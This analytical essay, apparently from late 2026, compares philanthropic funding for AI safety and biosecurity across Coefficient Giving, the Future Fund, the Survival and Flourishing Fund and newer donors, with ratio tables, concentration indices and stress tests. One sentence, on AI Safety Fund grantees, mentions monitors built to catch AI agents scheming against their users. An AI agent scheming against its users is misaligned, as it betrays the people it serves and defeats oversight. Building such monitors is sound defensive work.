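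### The funder's own figures since 2024

Coefficient Giving reports committing $168 million to AI safety and $30 million to biosecurity in 2024, a ratio of 5.6 to 1. In 2025 it committed $351 million and $65 million, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Both programmes slightly more than doubled, and biosecurity grew a little faster, but the gap between them widened from $138 million to $286 million.

The 2026 figure for AI, over $1 billion, is a forecast for the whole year, while the biosecurity figure, over $150 million, covers only the months up to early September. Their ratio is about 6.7 to 1, but that would be right for the full year only if the biosecurity team made no more grants. If the team kept up the pace of the first eight months, it would commit about $225 million, and the ratio would be about 4.4 to 1. A steady pace is a rough assumption, given that Coefficient Giving committed $352 million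 to AI in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

### Piecing together the earlier years

Cremer and Kemp's totals run up to the start of December 2021 and are not broken down by year. The 2022 grants labelled as AI risk in Open Philanthropy's public database add up to about $72 million. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts the AI figure for 2023 at $46 million.

Biosecurity grants in 2022 and 2023 can be estimated by subtraction. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* gives a running total of more than $260 million, spread over more than 140 grants. Subtracting Cremer and Kemp's $99 million and the amounts for 2024 and 2025 leaves the two missing years:

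$260 million − $99 million − $30 million − $65 million = $66 million

This estimate is rough because the running total has no date. The total cannot include all the 2026 grants, since the known amounts would then come to at least $344 million. Open Philanthropy gave less than $66 million in 2022 and 2023 if the total includes some of those grants, and more if it omits unpublished grants from 2024 and 2025.

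| Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | AI safety | Biosecurity | Ratio | Source and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 to November 2021 | $196 million | $99 million | 2.0 to 1 | Cremer and Kemp; no split by year |
| 2022 | $72 million | Unknown | Unknown | Public grants database |
| 2023 | $46 million | Unknown | Unknown | *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* |
| 2022 and 2023 together | $118 million | About $66 million | 1.8 to 1 | Biosecurity estimated by subtraction |
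| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 5.6 to 1 | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 5.4 to 1 | Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion (full-year forecast) | Over $150 million (to early September) | About 4.4 to 6.7 to 1 | Coefficient Giving; different periods |

In the table, the jump appears to come in 2024, but the source of the AI figures also changes that year.

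### What the AI figures include

Coefficient Giving's AI figures cover technical safety research, security and field-building (recruiting and training people to work on the problem). Technical grants alone came to $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, according to its letter for 2025. These grants were 1.5 times biosecurity spending in 2024 and 2.4 times in 2025.

In 2022 Open Philanthropy classified much of its field-building as effective altruism community growth. The longtermist grants in that category came to about $72 million. They included $2 million for BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety, but also money for translations, a magazine and student groups. If half of that $72 million counted as AI field-building, the AI total for 2022 would rise from $72 million to $108 million.

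*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, an outside count based on public grant data, found $63.6 million of AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy in 2024, 38% of the funder's own figure of $168 million. It counts only work on risks from advanced AI, and the public data may have been incomplete. Using the lower figure reduces the 2024 ratio from 5.6:1 to 2.1:1, a difference about as large as the whole apparent change since 2021.

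For 2025, the outside count is higher than Coefficient Giving's own. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest on the crowdfunding site Manifund, estimates that the funder gave $400 million to AI safety. This estimate is the sum of public grants from two funds, one for AI and one for opportunities across global catastrophic risks. The outside counts alone imply that the funder's AI giving grew more than sixfold in a year, while its own figures show that it doubled.

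### Work that belongs to both fields

Some grants deal with both AI and pandemics. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totaling $2.32 million for Global Shield, which campaigns for policies against global catastrophes, and placed the work in both focus areas. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness"* includes the larger grant, worth $2.17 million, but labels it as AI. Open Philanthropy also filed a $37,000 grant to the biosecurity group SecureBio under AI, because it funded improvements to an AI benchmark.

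These sums are small, but the biosecurity total is small enough that modest reclassifications would change the ratio. If $10 million of the AI spending in 2024 went to preventing AI-enabled biological attacks, counting it as biosecurity would cut the ratio from 5.6 to 1 to about 4 to 1. Moving $10 million from biosecurity to AI instead would raise it to 8.9 to 1.

Biosecurity totals also depend on whether they include science grants. Open Philanthropy's *Science Supporting Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* describes a separate programme that had made 16 grants worth more than $36 million for research on infectious disease, detection and treatments. It is unclear whether Cremer and Kemp's $99 million figure or the later running total includes these grants.

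The problem also affects newer donors. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecasts $250 million for AI safety in 2026 from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation's programme on resilience to AI also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people. If even a small share of the $250 million went to biosecurity, it would noticeably increase funding for the field, on which Coefficient Giving spent $65 million in 2025.

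### When a grant counts

Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists the full amount of each grant under its award date, even if the money is meant to last several years. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) describes a grant of $16 million over three years, recommended in January 2017, for a biosecurity think tank at Johns Hopkins University. Because the database counts the whole grant in 2017, biosecurity funding looked exceptionally high that year and low in 2018, although the centre could spend about $5.3 million in each.

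AI awards are just as uneven. Three grants made up more than half of Open Philanthropy's AI total for 2022. A linear trend explains only about 42% of the variation in its yearly AI totals from 2015 to 2021, so the change between any two years is weak evidence of the trend.

Multi-year grants can also distort the ratio. Suppose a funder commits $300 million to AI over three years and $50 million to biosecurity over one. The ratio of commitments is 6 to 1, but if the money is paid evenly, grantees receive it at a ratio of 2 to 1 in the first year. Some recent AI commitments are multi-year. Coefficient Giving's 2026 grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. These average about $35 million and $23 million a year. It is unclear whether biosecurity grants tend to be shorter.

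Spending in recent years looks lower than it was because some grants are recorded late. A commenter on *EA Funds a simple analysis of grants* complained that EA Funds, a group of smaller grantmaking funds, had taken a year to correct its 2022 total. Open Philanthropy's public database may at one point have been missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks.

Volunteers have tried to combine these records since 2022. Foerster (2026), in *EA Grants Database*, introduced a site that uses a script to gather data from major funders. On its first day, a user noticed that it showed no Coefficient Giving grants after September, although the funder had published some, and Foerster fixed the error. Manifund's *Trace* (2026) combines more than twenty sources, but AI assigns most of its cause labels, and Manifund warns that they may be wrong. A mislabelled grant matters little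 in a total for all causes, but it could noticeably change the total for a small field such as biosecurity.

### All the funders together

Spending by all longtermist funders is harder to track than Open Philanthropy's alone. Todd (2021), in *How are resources in EA allocated across issues?*, estimated that AI and biosecurity each received about 10% of effective altruist funding, or roughly $40 million, in 2019, the year FTX was founded. 80,000 Hours, which published the figures, cautioned that they were extremely rough.

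*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* lists about $80 million in AI safety funding for 2023 from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Its total for 2024 is $111 million, which includes grants from OpenAI and the US National Science Foundation. The 2024 total uses an outside estimate for Open Philanthropy, and replacing that estimate with the funder's own figure raises the total to about $216 million.

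The 2025 and 2026 totals below come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. They include some double counting because funders sometimes give through one another. There seem to be no similar totals for biosecurity in recent years.

| Year | AI safety | Biosecurity | Ratio | What the figures include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2018 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No usable split by field |
| 2019 | $40 million | $41 million | 1.0 to 1 | All effective altruist funding, as estimated by Todd |
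| 2020 and 2021 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No usable split by field |
| 2022 | $92 million | About $63 million | 1.5 to 1 | Open Philanthropy, and the Future Fund up to June |
| 2023 | $80 million | About $33 million | 2.4 to 1 | Three funders for AI, Open Philanthropy alone for biosecurity |
| 2024 | $111 million or $216 million | Unknown | Unknown | Outside count, or the same with the funder's own figure |
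| 2025 | About $550 million | Unknown | Unknown | Main AI safety funders |
| 2026 | About $1.8 billion | Unknown | Unknown | Forecasts for the main AI safety funders |

The biosecurity figures for 2022 and 2023 assume that Open Philanthropy gave half of the estimated $66 million in each year.

### Did the ratio jump in 2023?

Open Philanthropy's AI grants fell by 36% between 2022 and 2023, from $72 million to $46 million, so its ratio of AI to biosecurity grants could have risen only if its biosecurity grants fell even faster. For the ratio to reach 5 to 1 in 2023, biosecurity grants would have had to fall to about $9 million, from $57 million in 2022. This is consistent with the records, but if the two-year biosecurity total of about $66 million were split evenly, the 2023 ratio would be only 1.4 to 1.

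Open Philanthropy's AI awards averaged about $6 million a month from January to October 2022. They rose to nearly $11 million in November, then fell to $1.3 million in December, when the pause on new commitments was in force. The shortage of money after FTX failed seems to have slowed AI grantmaking as well, although one month's figures prove little.

The combined figures fit the FTX explanation better. Biosecurity funding fell by almost half, from about $63 million to $33 million, while AI funding fell by 13%. The ratio of AI to biosecurity funding rose from 1.5 to 2.4.

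However, the 2022 total leaves out the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, this fund gave at most $23 million to AI safety from 2019 to 2022 and $30 million in 2023 alone. Even if it gave all $23 million in 2022, the ratio would be 1.8 to 1 that year and would still rise modestly in 2023. That remaining rise depends on how Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants were spread over the two years. If $43 million of the $66 million came in 2023, the combined ratio would have fallen from about 2.2 to 1.9.

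The $36 million of science grants could also produce a jump in Open Philanthropy's ratio. If the funder made those grants before December 2021, and the later running total includes them but Cremer and Kemp's figure does not, its ratio would be about 1.5 to 1 up to 2021 and 3.9 to 1 in 2022 and 2023. If the FTX account is right, the ratio should have risen in this way, but it should also have stayed high, and it was only 2.1 to 1 in the outside count for 2024.

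Open Philanthropy was giving more to both AI and biosecurity in 2024 than it had on average before FTX, so any rise in the ratio between them came from faster growth in AI spending rather than cuts to biosecurity. From 2015 to 2021 it gave an average of about $28 million a year to AI and $14 million to biosecurity. By its own figures for 2024, AI spending was six times its earlier average and biosecurity spending a little over twice. By the outside count, both were somewhat more than twice their averages. Volunteers' tallies of public grants also suggest that AI funding rose while funding for Open Philanthropy's other longtermist work stayed roughly level.

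FTX's collapse may still have left biosecurity worse off, though the loss would not appear in Open Philanthropy's record. The Future Fund had awarded $30 million to biorisk by June 2022, about as much as Open Philanthropy committed to biosecurity in all of 2024. If the fund had survived and kept giving at even half its early pace, biosecurity would have received more than twice as much from the two funders in 2024 as it did from Open Philanthropy alone.

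The timing also fits poorly with the explanation based on arguments and events. Open Philanthropy's known AI grants fell in the year after ChatGPT came out, though a shortage of money could have delayed an increase. Technical AI grants then more than tripled in 2025, after staff concluded that researchers now lacked money and talent more than promising ideas. Coefficient Giving spread the money over more than 200 grants.

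This is the clearest surge in AI funding in any of the records, and it came more than two years after FTX failed. It was largely a shift within AI safety. Technical research rose from 27% to 45% of the funder's AI spending, while the ratio of all AI spending to biosecurity spending fell from 5.6 to 5.4. Both programmes grew rapidly after Oehlsen took charge, but the change of leadership had little visible effect on the balance between them.

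## Whether separate decision-makers choose the same balance

Open Philanthropy's own record cannot show whether AI's lead over biosecurity came from the staff's preferences or from the strength of the evidence. Others who gave money away for the same purposes should have chosen roughly the same balance if the lead followed from evidence everyone could see, and a different one if it reflected one funder's taste. Their choices varied widely, from over three dollars for biosecurity per dollar for AI to more than ten dollars for AI per dollar for biosecurity.

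### Three groups spending one fortune

The Future Fund chose its first 262 awards through regranting, an open call and its staff's own searches. It gave regrantors budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, starting with 20 regrantors in late February 2022 and reaching more than 100 by early April. Over 60 other people had no budget but could recommend grants on a shortened form. Staff picked 69 projects from the open call and found another 25 themselves.

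| Who chose | AI | Biorisk | AI-to-biosecurity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors and recommenders | 60 awards, $11 million | 11 awards, $1 million | 11 to 1 |
| Staff, from open applications | 15 awards, $5 million | 16 awards, $12 million | 0.4 to 1 |
| Staff, from their own search | 1 award, $5 million | 3 awards, $18 million | 0.3 to 1 |

The fund rounded these sums to the nearest million, so the regrantors' true ratio could be anywhere between about 7:1 and 23:1. Even 7:1 is far above the staff's ratio.

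Here a handful of staff, led by a former Open Philanthropy grantmaker, favoured biosecurity, while the large group they gave budgets to favoured AI. Critics who blame AI's lead on a few powerful grantmakers would expect the opposite.

The staff had chosen the regrantors, however, and never published their names. When readers asked for a list by subject, others replied that applicants would pester the regrantors and tailor proposals to please them. If most regrantors worked on AI, the 11 to 1 ratio mainly reflects the staff's choice of regrantors.

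Cost must also have mattered. About two-thirds of the regrants were below $50,000, which could pay an AI researcher for a few months but would cover little laboratory work. Biorisk awards from the open call averaged $750,000, more than the smallest regrantors could spend in total. But regrantors also made 11 awards of at least $500,000, and at most two of these could have been for biorisk, given how small their biorisk total was. They also made few cheap biorisk grants, although policy research like Braden Leach's cost no more than a typical AI project.

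A few large awards may exaggerate the differences between decision-makers, but the differences remain without them. Regrantors made more than five times as many awards in AI as in biorisk, so their preference for AI did not depend on one or two large grants. Without the $10 million award to HelixNano, the grants that staff found themselves still favoured biorisk, by $8 million to $5 million.

The three channels also affected one another. Staff screened every regrant, usually within 72 hours, so they could see money going to AI and focus their own search on biosecurity. Grants from the open call depended on who applied. The fund partly randomised whether people received a budget or only the shortened form. Comparing the two groups might have shown whether control of a budget changed what people supported, but the fund seems never to have published a comparison before its team resigned.

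Selection and cost probably explain much of the gap between regrantors and staff, but the figures are still evidence against the idea that AI leads only because so few people make the decisions. They fit better with the argument in *Doing EA Better* that people throughout the movement share a background and its blind spots.

### Jaan Tallinn's panels

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is a better test because its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, made his money separately from Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. Of the $34.2 million in its 2025 round, about $29.4 million went to AI and $2.6 million to biosecurity, a ratio of 11 to 1. Coefficient Giving's ratio that year was about half as high.

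These figures come from an outside analyst who used the websites of all 89 organisations in the round to assign each to one or two causes. The low estimate for a cause included only grants to organisations that clearly worked mainly on it. The high estimate added the full grant of every organisation that worked on it partly, and the final figure was the midpoint. The analyst considered only the last two years of each organisation's work, because many had recently switched to AI.

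| Cause | Low | High | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $28.2 million | $30.6 million | $29.4 million |
| Biosecurity | $2.3 million | $2.9 million | $2.6 million |

The ratio therefore lies between about 10 to 1 and 14 to 1. The analyst expected corrections to change each cause's amount by at most a few percent of the total. An error of 3% of the total would hardly affect the AI figure, but it would be about $1 million, or 40% of the biosecurity money.

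The low estimate for biosecurity is exactly the sum of two grants listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025): $754,000 for SecureBio and $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA. SecureBio received the money for both, so nearly all of the fund's biosecurity giving that year depended on one panel of judges favouring one organisation.

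The fund uses the S-process. Each judge, or "recommender", describes how much good each additional dollar given to each applicant would do. Tallinn describes in the same way how much he values deferring to each judge, and software simulates many ways of dividing the money. He can then adjust the results. In 2025 twelve judges sat on three panels, and the fund also created an artificial judge by averaging their views.

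| Judges | Total recommended | To SecureBio and SecureDNA | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main panel | $14.97 million | $2.18 million | 14.5% |
| Freedom panel | $13.99 million | $77,000 | 0.6% |
| Fairness panel | $1.8 million | Nothing | 0% |
| Average of all judges | $3.58 million | Nothing | 0% |

If the whole round had followed the main panel, the two projects would have received about $5 million. The main panel had no obvious leaning toward biosecurity, since two of its six members, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety. The freedom and fairness panels gave low figures, but they may not have thought badly of the two projects. Their themes have little to do with pandemics, and a judge has less reason to support a project that another panel has already funded.

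Tallinn pledged about $9.7 million of the round on the condition that other donors gave too. Nearly all of it was for AI, and none was for SecureBio or SecureDNA. If no other donors had given, the ratio would have fallen to about 8 to 1.

### The fund before and after FTX

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also publishes a list of its past grants, and its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* give the size of each round up to 2024. The table includes only grants for plainly biological work, so it leaves out the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that covers both fields and received about $1.1 million in 2024.

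| Round | Total | Plainly biosecurity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2022 | $8.1 million | $0.5 million | 6% |
| Second half of 2022 | $10 million | None evident | 0% |
| First half of 2023 | $21 million | None evident | 0% |
| Second half of 2023 | $11.7 million | $1.5 million | 13% |
| 2024 | $19.9 million | $0.5 million | 2% |
| 2025 | $34.3 million | $2.3 million | 7% |
| 2026 | $63.6 million | $1.6 million | 3% |

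The total for the second half of 2023 excludes $9.6 million organised by Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme. The 2024 total excludes both a $4.1 million round for secure AI hardware and the grants the fund made without inviting applications.

The biosecurity share fluctuated with no clear trend. It was already small before FTX collapsed, so the collapse did not cause this fund's preference for AI.

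The first round of 2023 supports one part of the case against FTX, the claim that surviving donors failed to fill the gap in biosecurity. The fund's giving doubled to $21 million, but none of it clearly went to biosecurity. Three AI organisations that FTX had supported, the Alignment Research Center, Lightcone and Ought, received a total of $5.3 million. The list does not show who applied, so the judges may have had few biosecurity proposals to consider. SecureBio received $548,000 in the second half of the year, a little under half of its Future Fund award.

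To the analyst, advances in AI seemed to have pushed out a wider range of causes, such as nuclear risk and general preparation for disasters. ALLFED, which plans how to feed people after a global catastrophe, received $1.16 million in early 2023, $113,000 in 2024 and $30,000 in 2025. AI's gains therefore seem to have come more from these causes than from biosecurity, which had little funding to lose.

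### Small funders and large ratios

A ratio of 11 to 1 does not necessarily reflect a much stronger preference for AI than Coefficient Giving's 5.4 to 1, because a small donor may care about the total each field receives rather than the split of its own grants.

Suppose that in 2025 Tallinn's fund, with $32 million for the two fields, gave after Coefficient Giving's $351 million for AI and $65 million for biosecurity, and wanted their combined giving to reach a ratio of *t* to 1. If it gives *b* million dollars to biosecurity, it has 32 − *b* left for AI, so:

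351 + 32 − *b* = *t* × (65 + *b*)

*b* = (383 − 65*t*)/(1 + *t*)

| Combined ratio the small funder wants | Its AI grants | Its biosecurity grants | Its own ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | $22.3 million | $9.7 million | 2.3 to 1 |
| 5.6 to 1 | $29.1 million | $2.9 million | 10 to 1 |
| 6 to 1 | $32 million | Nothing | All AI |

The middle row is close to what happened. On these assumptions, Tallinn's fund and Coefficient Giving wanted almost exactly the same balance. A funder who wanted a balance of 6 to 1 would have given biosecurity nothing, while one who wanted 5 to 1 would have looked like a supporter of biosecurity.

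The real calculation is much less precise, because there are other donors and funders are uncertain about everyone's plans. The S-process also does not set a target for whole fields. But the example shows why different ratios are weak evidence that funders hold different beliefs. The Future Fund's staff may likewise have leaned towards biosecurity because Open Philanthropy already gave more to AI.

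### Funders that give more to biosecurity

A few funders work on biosecurity alone, but they publish little about how much they give in total. Sentinel Bio advises donors on preventing pandemics. Longterm Wiki's *Sentinel Bio Grant* records that Sentinel Bio advised an outside donor to give $1,076,000 to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which Open Philanthropy had supported years earlier. A specialist funder chooses its field before it compares grants, so its choices are little evidence of how a donor open to both fields would divide the money.

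Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs who have promised part of their wealth to charity, and its fund for global catastrophic risks is open to several causes. Its *New research and recommendations on catastrophic biological risks* endorsed SecureBio and IBBIS, a group that develops safeguards for the life sciences. It argued that most government spending on health security ignores the most extreme pandemics, but did not state how much Founders Pledge hoped to raise for either organisation. Longview Philanthropy, another adviser to large donors, has chosen differently, and its main private funds cover AI, digital sentience and nuclear weapons.

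The OpenAI Foundation is much larger. It put Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, in charge of a programme on resilience to AI. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba reported that the programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants across biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI model safety and the effects of AI on young people. The early OpenAI team believed that a good outcome depended mainly on solving the technical alignment problem. Zaremba now considers alignment only one part of the task, along with defences such as protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and early detection of outbreaks.

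The foundation has not published a split by area, but one large grant sets an upper limit on its ratio of model safety to biosecurity funding. SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* announced $17.2 million to detect new pathogens faster, over half of what Open Philanthropy committed to all of biosecurity in 2024. If the grant is part of the $130 million and everything else went to model safety, the ratio would be about 6.6 to 1. Two other areas share the money, so the true ratio is probably lower, and biosecurity could even have received more than model safety.

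This looks like a separate judgement that biosecurity deserves more. The talks with SecureBio began in May 2025, after one of its staff met Yo Shavit, who then worked on national security policy at OpenAI and worried that future models could help attackers cause a pandemic. Months of discussion and checks followed.

But the foundation has its own interest in which work it funds, because its endowment is a stake of about a quarter in OpenAI and the two boards are almost identical. Funding defences against misuse lets OpenAI keep improving its models, whereas some AI safety work would slow it down. Because SecureBio also evaluates OpenAI's models for biological risks, it accepted no limits on what it may publish and restricted the grant to its detection team, which has separate leadership and budgets from the evaluators.

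### How independent the choices are

Nearly all of these funders have backed SecureBio. It received money from the Future Fund, Tallinn and the OpenAI Foundation, and Founders Pledge recommended it. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio Nucleic Acid Observatory* shows that Open Philanthropy was supporting it by August 2023. Backing from five funders would be strong evidence of SecureBio's quality if each had investigated it independently, but hardly better evidence than backing from one if they had all asked the same expert.

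Statisticians can express the difference as an effective number of opinions. If *n* judges are equally reliable and each pair's errors have a correlation of *r*, their average is as informative as

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, five funders are worth about 1.7. With a correlation of only 0.3, a hundred regrantors are worth about 3.3. Nobody has measured the correlation among these funders, but their overlapping advisers, staff and donors suggest that it is substantial.

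Some of the clearest links between funders are in biosecurity. Andrew Snyder-Beattie of Open Philanthropy reviewed the Founders Pledge report before publication. Christian Ruhl, who wrote the report, now works on Snyder-Beattie's team at Coefficient Giving. The OpenAI Foundation has similar links. Zaremba thanks Jacob Trefethen, who used to manage science grants at Open Philanthropy, for help with his essay. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano had joined its board. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, which had received grants from both the Future Fund and Tallinn.

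Tallinn's judges are somewhat more varied and have included critics of effective altruism's institutions and researchers on fairness in AI. But three of the six judges named in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) returned in 2025. Another of the six, Benjamin Todd, had helped shape effective altruism's priorities through his work at 80,000 Hours. Tallinn's own priorities also guide the judges, though the judges may depart from them.

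Even Tallinn's and Moskovitz's money is no longer separate. Moskovitz joined the fund's 2026 round, in which the listed grants add up to about $29 million from him and $34 million from Tallinn. Moskovitz gave $1.56 million of the $1.62 million for SecureBio and SecureDNA. Tallinn's contribution to the two fell from $2.25 million in 2025 to $61,000, perhaps because Moskovitz's money had made his less necessary. Counting the fund as independent of Coefficient Giving would now be partly wrong.

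Decision-makers spending the same donor's money do not always agree, though. Moskovitz's largest grant in that round was $3 million to Lightcone, which Good Ventures had refused to support. Either the judges were free to spend his money as they chose, or he had changed his mind.

Funders further from this network offer better evidence, but several have chosen projects where the two fields meet. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026) describes research on whether AI models' scores on biology tests predict what they can do in a real laboratory. The British government is putting £100 million into an AI biosecurity lab, as Stan reported in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in computing credits and model access, but no cash.

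AI companies have taken a similar approach through the AI Safety Fund, which Tallinn also backs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients sharing more than $5 million. They include Apollo Research, for monitors that catch AI agents scheming against their users, and the California Institute of Technology, for a system to detect proteins designed to mimic dangerous ones. These funders evidently take AI-enabled biological threats seriously, but funding a project that belongs to both fields doesn't show which field they would put first.

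## How concentrated funding is now and what another shock would do

When FTX failed, AI safety and biosecurity lost one large funder but still had Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, remains the largest funder in both fields, and neither field has a second funder of similar size. Over the past year, new donors have made AI safety less dependent on Coefficient Giving. Biosecurity has gained fewer new donors, so losing Coefficient Giving, or even a modest change in its priorities, would affect biosecurity much more.

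### Concentration in AI safety

The concentration index is the sum of the squares of all funders' shares. If the funders give *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on out of a total of *X*, the index is

*H* = (*x*₁/*X*)² + (*x*₂/*X*)² + …

A field with one funder scores 1, and a field with four equal funders scores 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same score.

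The November 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates what the main funders gave in 2025 and will give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Squared share | Expected 2026 | Squared share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | 0.522 | $1,000 million | 0.292 |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | 0 | $250 million | 0.018 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 0.011 | $200 million | 0.012 |
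| Macroscopic | $30 million | 0.003 | $100 million | 0.003 |
| Astralis Foundation | Unknown | Left out | $100 million | 0.003 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 0.004 | $64 million | 0.001 |
| Lightcone Commons | None | 0 | $45 million | 0.001 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | 0.001 | $40 million | Under 0.001 |
| Smaller funders | $17 million | Under 0.001 | $53 million | Under 0.001 |
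| **Total** | **$566 million** | **0.54** | **$1,852 million** | **0.33** |

Coefficient Giving's share fell from 72% to 54%. The concentration index fell from 0.54, equivalent to about 1.8 equal funders, to 0.33, equivalent to three. Coefficient Giving more than doubled its giving, but the index fell because other funders grew faster. They include Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, and Astralis, a European foundation that pools money from more than a dozen donors. Lightcone Commons, which Lightcone launched in July 2026, combines several donors' money using a method like the Survival and Flourishing Fund's.

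The 2026 figures are partly guesses. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by November, and some of its $250 million may go to biosecurity or other work. Without the foundation, the index for 2026 would be 0.42.

The table also lists some of Moskovitz's money under other funders. He supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Adding both sums to Coefficient Giving's total raises its share to 56%. Tallinn's money is also split, with about $35 million in his own fund and a planned $10 million in Lightcone Commons. Counting each man's money as a single source raises the index to 0.35.

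The index is also lower if Coefficient Giving's donors are counted separately. Donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna supplied about a fifth of its funds across all causes in 2025. If the same was true of its $1 billion for AI, and 20 outside donors gave $10 million each, Moskovitz and Tuna's share of all AI safety funding would be 45%, and the index would fall from 0.35 to 0.24. The lower figure is the better guide to the damage if the couple lost their fortune, but the higher one is better if Coefficient Giving's staff made a mistake, because the outside donors might all follow the same advice.

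Expertise is about as concentrated as money. The *Bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving has the equivalent of 75 full-time staff working on AI safety, out of about 140 at all the funders in the table. The OpenAI Foundation has publicly named three people on its AI resilience team.

### Concentration in biosecurity

Coefficient Giving would commit about $225 million to biosecurity in 2026 if it kept up its pace from the first eight months. The other known sums are $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation for SecureBio and $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, nearly all of which is Moskovitz's money. Coefficient Giving and Moskovitz would therefore supply 93% of the known total of $244 million.

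This overstates the concentration, because Sentinel Bio, Founders Pledge and other donors publish too little data to include. A wider definition of the field changes the result even more. Rough estimates of yearly spending on biosecurity, broadly defined, are $370 million for the Wellcome Trust, $330 million for the Gates Foundation, $180 million for the vaccine coalition CEPI and $110 million for the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Wellcome and Gates both help fund CEPI, so these figures count some money twice.

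| What counts as biosecurity funding in 2026 | Share of Coefficient Giving and Moskovitz | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|
| Known longtermist funding | 93% | 0.87 |
| The same, with six more donors giving an assumed $10 million each | 75% | 0.57 |
| Known longtermist funding and the four health funders | 18% | 0.22 |
| All known funders and one government spending an assumed $5 billion | 4% | 0.65 |

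The government in the last row is hypothetical, but it shows a weakness of the index. Adding it makes Coefficient Giving almost irrelevant yet raises the index, because the field would then depend on one government's budget.

The narrow definition is better for judging what would happen to the organisations discussed so far. In *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, Ruhl criticises traditional philanthropists for neglecting the worst threats in their health spending, as Founders Pledge criticised governments. Ruhl works for Coefficient Giving, so he is not neutral, but the point seems right. A large programme for vaccines against known diseases would help in some engineered pandemics, but it would not pay the staff of a group that screens DNA orders.

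### Two stress tests

In the first test, Coefficient Giving leaves both fields and Moskovitz stops giving through other funds. In the second, Coefficient Giving moves $100 million, a tenth of its AI budget, to biosecurity.

| | AI safety | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Expected funding in 2026 | $1,852 million | $244 million |
| After the largest funder leaves | $818 million (down 56%) | $17 million (down 93%) |
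| After it moves $100 million | $1,752 million (down 5%) | $344 million (up 41%) |

AI safety would lose more than half its money, but the remaining $818 million would still exceed the total the listed funders gave in 2025. Organisations that had grown to match 2026 budgets would have to shrink, and AI safety would also lose its largest group of experienced grantmakers. In biosecurity, almost all the known remaining money would be one grant to one organisation. Even counting the six additional donors, biosecurity would lose three-quarters of its funding.

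The index for AI safety would fall to 0.19 after such a loss because the remaining funders would be more equal. This fall could be mistaken for an improvement, but the index does not measure whether those funders have enough money.

A sudden exit is unlikely, since the couple want to give faster and many grants run for years. The second test is much easier to imagine because it doesn't require a donor to lose a fortune, and one executive already oversees both budgets. The effects on the two budgets are so unequal because the AI budget is much larger. If a funder gives *R* dollars to AI for every dollar to biosecurity and moves a fraction *f* of the AI money to biosecurity, its AI budget falls by *f* and its biosecurity budget grows by *f* × *R*. With a ratio of 4.4 to 1, moving a tenth of the AI money raises the biosecurity budget by 44% and lowers the ratio to 2.8 to 1.

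Moving a tenth of the biosecurity budget to AI safety would cut biosecurity's total funding by 9% and raise AI safety's by about 1%. The present balance is therefore fragile. A change of opinion that hardly affects AI safety could transform biosecurity, and reversing it a year later would cut biosecurity's funding by 29%, just after its organisations had hired more people.

Whether moving the money would do good depends on how a funder values the two fields. On Open Philanthropy's usual assumption of logarithmic returns, moving $100 million helps if

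*w*<sub>bio</sub> × ln(344/244) > *w*<sub>AI</sub> × ln(1,852/1,752)

where each *w* is again the weight that the funder gives to a field. This holds unless AI matters more than about 6.2 times as much as biosecurity. If the money from the four health funders does the same kind of good, however, biosecurity already has $1,234 million and the threshold drops to about 1.4. So two funders could agree about the dangers of AI and pandemics and still disagree about the budget, because one counts Wellcome and Gates as part of the field and the other doesn't.

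### Arguments for a large expert funder

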